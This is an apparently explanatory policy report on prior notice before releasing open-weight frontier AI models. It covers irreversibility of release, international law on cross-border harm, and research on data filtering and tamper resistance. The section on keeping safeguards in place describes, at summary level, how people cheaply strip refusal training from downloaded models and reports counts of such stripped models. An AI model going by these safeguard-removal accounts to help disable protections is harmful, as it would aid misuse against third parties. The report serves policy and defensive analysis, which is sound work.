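# Prior notification before releasing open-weight frontier AI models

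## What is an open-weight release, and what would prior notice of one involve?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without asking the company that made it. Developers in China, the United States and France published large models this way in the last three months of 2026. Prior notification would require a developer to tell a public authority, or one government to tell another, about such a release before it happens. It would matter most for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, because a weaker model adds little to what people can already do.

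### From training to download

A large language model is essentially a large collection of numbers, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model predicts text well. The final values are called weights, and they hold much of what the model has learned.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, and heavy compression reduces that to about 1.4 terabytes, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Anyone can download the files, but a single consumer graphics card almost certainly can't run the model. Firms with their own data-centre chips can run it, as can customers who rent them. Some other open-weight models are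 small enough to run on a laptop or phone.

To publish a model's weights, a developer saves them as files, chooses a licence and uploads the files and licence to a host, a website that stores and distributes them. Developers usually use Hugging Face, which holds more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey of open AI. Moonshot uploaded the K3.1 Pro weights there on 4 November.

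The licence sets out what users may do. According to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), over 80% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters (weights) have fairly permissive licences that allow modification and commercial use. Stricter terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though Meta's licence expressly forbade it.

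Hardly any of these uploads would interest a government. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) reports that 85.6% of models in Hugging Face's summer survey had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. But download counts would be a poor guide to which models deserve notice. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Download counts also exist only after release, which is too late for a duty to give prior notice.

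An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open-source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or replicate the work. Few large developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A regulator who downloads the weights can therefore run and test the model but cannot see what data it was trained on. Regulators could ask the developer to describe that data in the notice.

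### Access through a company's servers

Most people who use Claude or GPT do so through an app, or through software that sends requests to an API (a way for one program to call another). The model's weights stay on machines that the company controls, so the company can watch for misuse, block an account, quickly add a filter or switch the model off.

Moonshot used some of that control in July 2026. Krywko reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot has no such control over copies on other people's machines. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that developers cannot recall a downloaded model, and that users can often remove its safeguards, the training or filters that make it refuse harmful tasks.

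Many models are available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, runs on the company's Bedrock cloud service, and customers can also download the weights from Hugging Face, as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Sometimes the hosted version comes first. On 24 October, Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to paying users and promised on its product site, Kimi, to release the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms the release.

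During those eleven days, Moonshot was already selling the model, and the whole industry knew roughly when the files would appear. A short waiting period would have fitted within that time with little burden on the company. Ergo had no such gap between a hosted launch and the release of its weights. For a release like that, any waiting period delays the whole launch unless the developer offers a hosted version first.

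### Who publishes, and why

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them on 3 December 2026, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. The top American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and closed models had passed K3.1 Pro's level about three months earlier. Hedlin lists Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as capable Chinese models.

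More American developers release open-weight models than a year ago. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab offers its Inkling models and the chipmaker Nvidia offers its Nemotron series. OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models, but provide access to their most capable systems only through their own servers. In France, Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October after three more weeks of training, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

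A model's national label can be misleading. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters that appeared between January and July 2026 were Chinese models that someone had trained further, compressed or converted for particular chips. If a duty to notify falls on the country a model comes from, someone has to decide which country that is for adapted models like these.

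Giving away an expensive model can make commercial sense. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that Moonshot can go on selling subscriptions and API access after rivals start hosting its model. American export controls have limited Chinese labs' supply of advanced chips since 2022, but once the weights are public, cloud companies elsewhere can run the model on their own hardware, so it reaches more users than Moonshot could serve on its own machines. Open releases also have political support from President Xi Jinping, who called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference in July.

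American companies have other motives. Amazon (2026) explains that customers want control, either to run a model on their own hardware or to customise it with their own data. Amazon also earns money when customers rent its servers for this work. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each uploaded more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, many of them tuned to the company's own chips, and Hugging Face regards these models partly as showcases for the hardware. Hedlin argues that if the United States stopped publishing models, Chinese ones would replace them and Washington would have less say over their safety.

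### Why other countries might expect a warning

Model weights uploaded in one country are available in every other country the same day, and nobody can reverse the release. This resembles a hazardous activity with effects across borders, such as a chemical plant on a river that flows into the next state. The state of origin, meaning the one with jurisdiction over the activity, decides whether the plant opens, while people downstream bear part of the risk but have no say in the decision. Governments have often dealt with this problem by agreeing that the state of origin should notify its neighbours first and hear their views. The case for prior notice of open-weight releases applies the same idea to model files. It depends on whether publication is irreversible and whether law made for factories and dams can be extended to it.

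### From notice to approval

A rule could require anything from a short form to a permit. In the mildest version, notice only, the developer tells the authority what it plans to publish and when. A standstill adds a fixed period during which the developer may not release the model. Pre-release assessment adds testing and a written analysis of the model's dangers. Consultation lets others, typically foreign governments, comment and receive an answer. Prior approval makes the release unlawful until an authority consents.

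Suppose a company called Alder, in country A, has trained a frontier model. On day 0 it opens a hosted version to customers and notifies country A's authority that it also plans to publish the weights. The table shows how that release would proceed under each rule, using invented time limits.

| Rule | Who does what, and when | Earliest lawful upload | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Day 0: Alder files a form naming the model, the host, the licence and the planned date. The authority acknowledges it. | Day 0, once Alder has filed | Only Alder |
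| Notice with a 30-day standstill | Day 0: Alder files. Days 1–30: officials study the form and warn whomever they think should prepare. | Day 30 | Only Alder; officials cannot extend the wait |
| Pre-release assessment | Day 0: Alder files. Days 1–40: testers examine the model. Day 40: Alder hands in their report and the 30-day standstill begins. | Day 70 | Only Alder; officials can send back an incomplete report |
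| Consultation | As above to day 40, when A's authority sends the report to countries B and C. Day 70: their comments are due. Day 80: A and Alder reply in writing. | Day 80 | Only Alder; B and C can object but not forbid |
| Prior approval | As above to day 80. Day 100: the authority says yes, no, or yes with conditions. | Day 100, after a yes | A's authority; B and C can only try to persuade it |

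Suppose the testers find on day 35 that the model gives real help with attacks on power grids. Under the assessment rule, Alder must include the finding in its report but may still publish the model on day 70. The finding can embarrass the company, worry its insurers or supply evidence for a later lawsuit, and any of these may change its mind. Under the consultation rule, B and C also learn of the danger and have forty days to protect their grids. An official can block the release only under the rule in the last row.

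Legislators could combine the steps in other ways, for instance by requiring consent without consulting anyone abroad. Small drafting choices can also change a rule's effect. An authority that may restart the 30 days whenever it wants more information can delay a release indefinitely, which amounts to a veto. When the authority doesn't respond, a permit that takes effect automatically after 30 days works much like a standstill.

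Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. This goes beyond a duty to assess those risks, because a model without such evidence could not be released openly. Whether it amounts to prior approval depends on whether the developer or the state judges the evidence.

Even bare notice can lead to a prohibition if a separate law lets the government ask a court to block an upload, because officials who know the release date can go to court before the weights are public.

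### Mistaking notice for permission

People often confuse notice with approval, and a recent Chinese case shows how easy that is. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed new export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of those technologies must register online before they export, identifying themselves, the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the rough value. The announcement does not require them to wait for an answer, so this is notice only. The form suits an ordinary sale better than an open-weight release, which anyone with an internet connection can download.

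Six days later, a social media account linked to Chinese state television reported that two AI companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called this an "approval", and the headline of Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, also suggests one. Readers could easily conclude that Beijing had examined the models and approved them, when the companies had completed a registration.

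The draft controls would ban some exports and require a licence, which is a form of prior approval, for others. But in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source releases of AI technology, so that developers could in most cases export as soon as they file. These developers would formally need permission but would in practice be giving notice, for as long as the ministry kept the licences automatic.

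## Can published weights be taken back?

The case for advance notice depends heavily on the claim that nobody can undo a release. In its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the US government that publishing weights is irreversible. Özcan and colleagues wrote that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Either statement could mean that nobody can recall the copies, that nobody can keep the safeguards in place, or that the developer can't repair a flaw in copies people have already downloaded. The evidence is strongest for the claim that nobody can recall the copies.

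### Recalling the copies

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The files spread by torrent, where people who download a file also share pieces of it with others, so no single server holds it. Someone also asked Meta on its GitHub page to add the torrent link. Five days after the leak, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

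On 20 March, Meta tried to slow the spread by sending GitHub, a code-sharing site, a copyright complaint about a repository that Meta said hosted the model or helped people download it (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the complaint to the original repository and other people's copies of it, 403 in total. This did not affect the torrents or the files on people's own disks. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg about the model's "unrestrained availability" (US Senate, 2023).

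Microsoft moved much faster a year later but was no more successful at taking a model back. Its researchers published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. In an apology on 16 April, quoted by Android Authority, they said they were completing the test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had by then put the model back on GitHub and Hugging Face. A cloud company had also started running it for customers, and OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* still invited readers to try it after the withdrawal.

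One of those re-uploads was still online in July 2026. Its page, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The people who re-uploaded it probably broke no rule, since Microsoft's team had chosen the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable right to copy and redistribute. Little may have been at stake, because Microsoft withdrew the model over a missed test, not a known danger. But although the company acted within hours, people had already copied the model.

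A removal can go even worse when it is announced in advance. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, said it would ban models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the files. Users organised on the chat service Discord, archived the models and moved them to Hugging Face, where a reporter found thousands of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That July a journalist sent Hugging Face the addresses of several, and the company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

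The most recent attempt partly succeeded. In 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to a volunteer project whose software strips safeguards from models. The project deleted its altered versions of Meta's Llama models from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. It could not delete the altered models that other people had made with the software and published themselves.

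These are the cases that made the news, and less publicized withdrawals may have worked. Most models on Hugging Face get so few downloads that deleting one early might well leave no copies elsewhere. But a frontier model attracts attention at once, and its developer could not confirm that a deletion had worked.

### Keeping the safeguards in place

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, says this later training is often just a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. A little more training, called fine-tuning, can undo the suppression.

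Removing the safety training from a published model costs very little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that did this to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. *Guardrails Under Test*, an August 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, gives the same price for reducing the refusal rate of a model that size to about 1%.

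Removing a model's safeguards has become easier since Llama 2 was released in 2023. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the work once took time and deep expertise. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's creator told the newspaper that he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own rigorously before launch.

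Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to alter one themselves. In July 2026 the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers had labelled as stripped of safeguards, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads don't measure the number of users, since one automated system can fetch the same file many times, but monthly uploads of these models grew from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026.

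*Guardrails Under Test* also reports a test in which the charity Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorism. Someone had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of the models, and those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole sample, models refused outright 57% of the time, so the safeguards that people remove were often weak to begin with.

Removing a model's safeguards can make it perform worse, and removal gets harder as models grow. Someone has removed the safeguards from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, but as of August 2026 there was no public evidence on whether this could be done to the much larger Kimi K3. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change.

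*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models can lose their safety training too. Many companies let paying customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, and researchers used this service to break the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. But the altered model stays on OpenAI's servers, where the company can inspect the customer's training data, close the account and delete the model.

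### Attempts at protection that lasts

If safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, a developer could try to keep it out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents on biology that could help a weapon-maker.

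Their filter flagged any document containing at least two keywords from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored the ones it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

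The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. Earlier protections, added after the main training, had mostly failed within a few hundred steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

That is a big improvement over a low starting point. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, it needed roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one modern data-centre chip can finish in less than a day. An amateur could afford the computing. Collecting the text would be harder, because an attacker has to find the missing knowledge before teaching it to a model.

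O'Brien and colleagues themselves found a more basic weakness in filtering. A model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it when someone pastes it into the prompt or a search tool retrieves it. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed outside tools as a limit, and people now routinely run models as agents with access to search.

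Other researchers have tried to make the weights resist change. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model until the attacks fail. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, a prominent version, out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate. They cite two earlier studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

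Work on filtering has continued, and several papers deal with its flaws:

- Filters miss things. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes how hard it is to label harmful text correctly at the scale of a training set. It describes methods that steer dangerous knowledge into particular weights, which the developer deletes before release. Some of these worked even when developers had identified only half of the harmful samples, a point at which ordinary filtering fails.
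- Filters also remove too much, because a few harmful lines can sit in an otherwise useful document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens. It also cites evidence that a model that has seen little harmful material can be harder to train to refuse correctly.
- Outsiders can put the missing data back. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2, a biological model trained without certain viral genomes. Other researchers fine-tuned it on those genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, though nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

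*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the strongest recent numbers. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the training data and, at intervals during training, also pushed the model away from predicting the unwanted text, using medical papers as a harmless stand-in for it. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one on that text, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. The side effects on other knowledge were more tolerable in larger models.

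These results can't be assumed to hold for frontier models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and 2,800 times as many as the one in *DETER*. More hopefully, Rathi and Radford, cited in the protein paper, found that filtering suppressed unwanted knowledge more strongly in larger models, but their largest had 1.8 billion parameters.

Filtering also probably works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing viruses, but breaking into computers draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing software, a skill many customers want. *Guardrails Under Test* similarly argues that a system that reasons like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives.

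Even so, developers already use filtering. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for its open-weight GPT-OSS models. Someone who strips the refusals from a filtered model gets less help in causing harm than they would from an unfiltered one.

### Repairing flaws found later

Suppose a developer learns three months after release that its model gives accurate help with a kind of attack nobody tested for. The developer can fix a hosted model for every user the same day, but if the weights are public, it can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch.

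Many users would switch to a corrected version. A business whose model writes insecure code has good reason to replace it, just as it would install a security update. The hosts and cloud companies that serve the model to others could also switch, and for ordinary defects this might work fairly well.

Releasing a corrected version works badly when the flaw harms someone other than the user. A person who wants help with an attack will keep the old version because it has the flaw. The developer also can't see who runs which version. The flaw may survive in derivatives, which are models other people have made by fine-tuning or compressing the original. Each of their makers would then have to repair or withdraw their own model.

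Blumenthal and Hawley drew this contrast in 2023, when they wrote that companies could update and control centralised models more effectively. Control over a closed model is imperfect, because filters can fail and weights can be stolen, but the company can still try to respond as soon as it learns of a problem.

### What still stands in a user's way

Someone who has the files can't necessarily use them. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes, even if compressed to half a byte per parameter. Fine-tuning takes more memory still. Very few individuals own such equipment.

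People who lack the hardware to run a large model can rent it, or use a model that someone else runs. *Guardrails Under Test* calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property" and describes how a company in a permissive country could remove a frontier model's safeguards and sell access to anyone with an account. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a large one, keeping much of the performance on modest hardware. Hardware costs therefore delay a lone amateur, but they wouldn't stop a state or a well-funded criminal group.

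Delisting a model also makes its weights harder to get. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He thinks a ban would push a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary users. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng for the opposite view, that weights spread worldwide within minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

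The history of LLaMA and WizardLM-2 supports Peng's claim that copies survive. It is weaker evidence of how many people would look for a copy that no major site carries, because major sites kept carrying WizardLM-2. Having fewer users is useful against dangers that grow with their number, such as fraud, but much less useful against a danger that a single competent group could cause.

A licence can take back published weights only from people who obey it. Under Meta's Llama licence, a user who breaks the terms loses the right to use the model and must delete it, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. That gives Meta something like a recall against companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. After LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, Stanford researchers who had built a model called Alpaca on LLaMA withheld Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that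 conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked files.

Age also partly reduces the risk from published weights, because users soon switch to newer models. WizardLM-2's developers compared it with versions of GPT-4 from 2023, and few people would choose it for serious work today. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that half of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But an outdated model can still do everything it could when it was released. A model that can find holes in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as programmers close those holes, whereas a model's explanation of how to make a pathogen more contagious would be just as good in ten years.

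### What is permanent

Only the claim about copies is literally true, and only once outsiders have the files. No developer, court or government can find every copy of a widely downloaded model, or confirm that none remain. Better engineering won't change that, because files are so easy to copy.

Removing a model's trained refusals is very easy. Restoring knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data is harder, perhaps much harder if the results from small models hold for large ones. A patch can reach everyone who wants it, but that leaves out the people a government would worry about most. How many people can run a dangerous model depends on chips, hosts and time, and a government can influence some of these after release. But it can't restore the situation before the upload, when one company held the only copies and could still retrain the model, delay its release or keep it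 on its own servers.

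## Does the law on cross-border harm cover the publication of weights?

The written rules probably don't cover the publication of weights. The fullest set, nineteen draft articles from 2001, applies to harm that follows from the physical nature of an activity, such as a flood when a dam breaks. The articles are based on an older, unwritten duty of governments to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't seriously harm other countries. That duty may well cover a release that a government knows is dangerous, but no international court has yet ruled on an AI model.

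The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law, wrote the articles. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a UN web page last updated in 2015, lists no agreement based on them. An article therefore binds a government only where it restates custom, a practice that states generally follow because they regard it as law.

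### The 2001 Articles, step by step

In the earlier example, testers at Alder, a company in country A, found that its model gives real help with attacks on power grids. Countries B and C would like to know this. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) includes a commentary on each article, which makes it fairly clear what country A would have to do if the articles applied.

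Article 1 covers lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another country "through their physical consequences". The activity must take place in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. Country A clearly has jurisdiction over Alder. Moonshot's releases are harder to assign to one state, because Moonshot is a Chinese company that puts its files on an American host. The Commission gives priority to the state where the activity takes place. If two states have jurisdiction, it expects each to comply. China would be the obvious state of origin, and the United States would perhaps have a duty as well.

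Under Article 2, the risk can be either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious. The standard is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a developer can't escape it by not testing its model. A frontier model that could help someone black out a country might fall under the articles even if such an attack were unlikely.

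Under Article 6, Alder would need country A's permission before the upload. Each state can choose what form the permission takes, but it must require new permission for any major change that raises the risk, which for a model might mean a more capable version. This goes well beyond prior notification, because a government that only collected a notice from Alder and waited 30 days wouldn't have done enough.

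Article 7 requires country A to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The Commission leaves the details to national law and expects the operator to carry out most of the assessment, while a public or private authority evaluates the result for the state. So Alder could run its own tests, but country A would be responsible for the conclusion. The tests would also have to cover foreign targets, since B's grid may run on different equipment from A's.

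If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires country A to notify B and C and to send them the assessment with the technical information behind it. A must then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding whether to permit the release. Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with a better model within four months, so a full six-month wait would have held back K3's weights until after its successor was on sale. Six months is the maximum, however, and a treaty on weights could set a shorter limit.

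A country that receives no notice can request it under Article 11 if it explains in writing why it has reasonable grounds for concern. The state of origin must then notify it or give reasons for refusing, and the two must consult if those reasons don't satisfy the other country. Moonshot announced the release of the K3.1 Pro weights eleven days in advance, which would have alerted any government that wanted to make such a request but would hardly have left enough time to finish the exchange.

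Article 9 gives B and C the right to consultations, in which all three countries look for acceptable preventive measures. Article 10 lists what they should weigh, including the degree of risk, the value of the activity to country A, the cost of prevention and the possible alternatives. Alternatives for Alder could include keeping the model on its own servers or training another version without the dangerous material. The countries should also compare their own standards. If B lets its companies publish equally capable weights without tests, it has weak grounds for demanding more of A. The Commission deliberately gave B and C no veto, so if the talks fail, A may go ahead, provided it takes their interests into account.

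Article 14 lets Country A withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but A must still share as much as it can in good faith, such as a general description of the danger. This rule suits model testing quite well. Alder's training methods are trade secrets, and a full record of how the model planned a blackout would help an attacker. B's grid operators could make good use of more limited information, such as the type of equipment at risk and the planned upload date.

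In an emergency, Article 17 requires country A to alert the affected countries at once by the fastest means it has. An emergency might arise if someone stole Alder's weights during the waiting period, or if a researcher discovered after release that the model could do something the testers missed. An alert would give country B a chance to protect its systems, but country A could not recall the weights the way it could shut down a dangerous reactor.

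### Which parts already bind governments

The duty to prevent serious cross-border harm is the most firmly established part of this law, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, treats it as customary law. It is a duty of due diligence, so a government must take reasonable measures but doesn't have to guarantee that no harm occurs. The International Law Commission describes the standard as the care expected of a good government. More dangerous activities require more care, and governments have to keep up with changes in technology.

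In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice added a duty to assess risks. Uruguay had authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills in 2005, on the river that forms its border with Argentina, despite strong Argentine objections (Payne, 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform a joint river commission before authorising the mill, but it did not find that the mill had unlawfully polluted the river.

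Uruguay's duty to inform the river commission came from a 1975 treaty between the two countries, but the duty to assess was broader. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the Court held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment before a planned industrial activity that could do significant harm across a border. McIntyre, in *The World Court’s Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, also reads the judgment as linking notice between states to customary due diligence. The Court treated its finding of a breach as sufficient redress, and the mill kept running.

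The duty to assess the risk of cross-border harm isn't limited to industrial activities, which matters because publishing a file isn't obviously one. In 2015, the International Court of Justice explained that the duty applies generally to planned activities that might do significant harm abroad. The ruling came in two joined cases, one about Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River and the other about a road Costa Rica had built along it. The Court also held that if the assessment confirms such a risk, the state must notify and consult the country concerned where that is necessary to decide on preventive measures.

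In *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice found neither Nicaragua nor Costa Rica in breach of a duty to notify. Nicaragua's dredging was too limited to create a significant risk, according to the American Society of International Law, so Nicaragua owed neither an assessment nor a notice. The court held that Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess the road, but saw no need to examine whether it should also have notified Nicaragua, because without an assessment that question didn't arise.

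For AI, this order of steps gives governments an awkward incentive to skip testing. A government that never has a model tested breaches the duty to assess but may never trigger the duty to notify. Lawyers also disagree about whether breaching these duties is unlawful in itself or only evidence of carelessness once harm has occurred. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, published by the European Society of International Law, argues that the answer had seemed clear until the 2015 judgment.

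Other parts of the 2001 Articles have less support as customary law. Neither judgment established a general six-month wait or a worldwide duty to license hazardous activities. The duty to give emergency warnings has a stronger basis. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. It based this duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity".

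So if this body of law covers weights, a government would owe other countries an assessment, and a warning if the assessment confirmed a significant risk, but it wouldn't owe them a fixed delay. Four problems make it uncertain whether the law covers weights.

### Does a file have physical consequences?

The International Law Commission chose the words "physical consequences" to exclude harm from monetary or social policy, such as a rise in interest rates. Its commentary also requires that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm follow from that quality by a law of nature. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that someone later uses the weapons in a war.

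By that standard, weights look like a stockpile that can't explode, because they do no harm until somebody runs them. One could argue that the eventual harm, such as a blackout or an epidemic, would be physical enough. The International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) explains that states often judge cyber operations by their effects, and that code that causes deaths or severely disrupts critical infrastructure can count as a use of force. Governments therefore don't regard code as harmless just because it isn't physical. But the rules on force concern attacks, and they don't change what the Commission wrote about hazardous activities.

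A better reply is that customary law covers more than the articles do. Coco and Dias (2024) make this argument about AI in *'Handle with Care'*. They accept that the Commission limited its articles to physical effects, but regard this as a practical choice. They cite claims for lost revenue, for anxiety about nuclear damage and for the cost of relocating people as evidence that the customary duty covers some non-physical harm. In their view, a state could breach the duty by allowing AI-enabled disinformation campaigns against another country's population, or the use of AI to intercept private data there.

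Coco and Dias's examples vary in strength. Fear of radiation and the cost of moving people both come from a physical danger, so they broaden what counts as harm more than what counts as a cause. They also cite a 1936 treaty under which governments must stop broadcasts from their territory that incite war. This example is closer to publishing weights, because a broadcast is only information. The Commission also cites the treaty as implying a duty to assess effects abroad. But the treaty binds only the countries that joined it, and they may have needed it because customary law didn't already cover broadcasts.

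The Commission is now reconsidering how far due diligence extends. It took up the subject as a separate topic in 2025, and its first report, by Penelope Ridings, appeared in spring 2026. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that states still disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace. In his July *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) asked whether due diligence is fundamentally about territory and neighbours or about how states should behave in general, and warned against treating environmental law as a template for everything else.

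The argument for covering weights would become much stronger if the Commission favoured the broader view. For now, Just Security is right to say only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. Governments that want certainty could write a treaty that leaves out the word "physical".

### Someone else's crime

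Alder's weights do no damage in country B until somebody uses them to attack its grid. That person may live in country D and have no connection with Alder. The stockpile example counts against coverage here too, because a human decision comes between the activity and the harm.

International law sometimes holds a state responsible for failing to stop other people's acts. In the Corfu Channel case, nobody proved who had laid the mines, but Albania must have known about them. The Court concluded that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Coco and Dias apply this principle to AI and point out that it extends to private wrongdoers and to things a government should have known. They suggest, for instance, that a state should know that an AI system may fail in situations it wasn't trained for.

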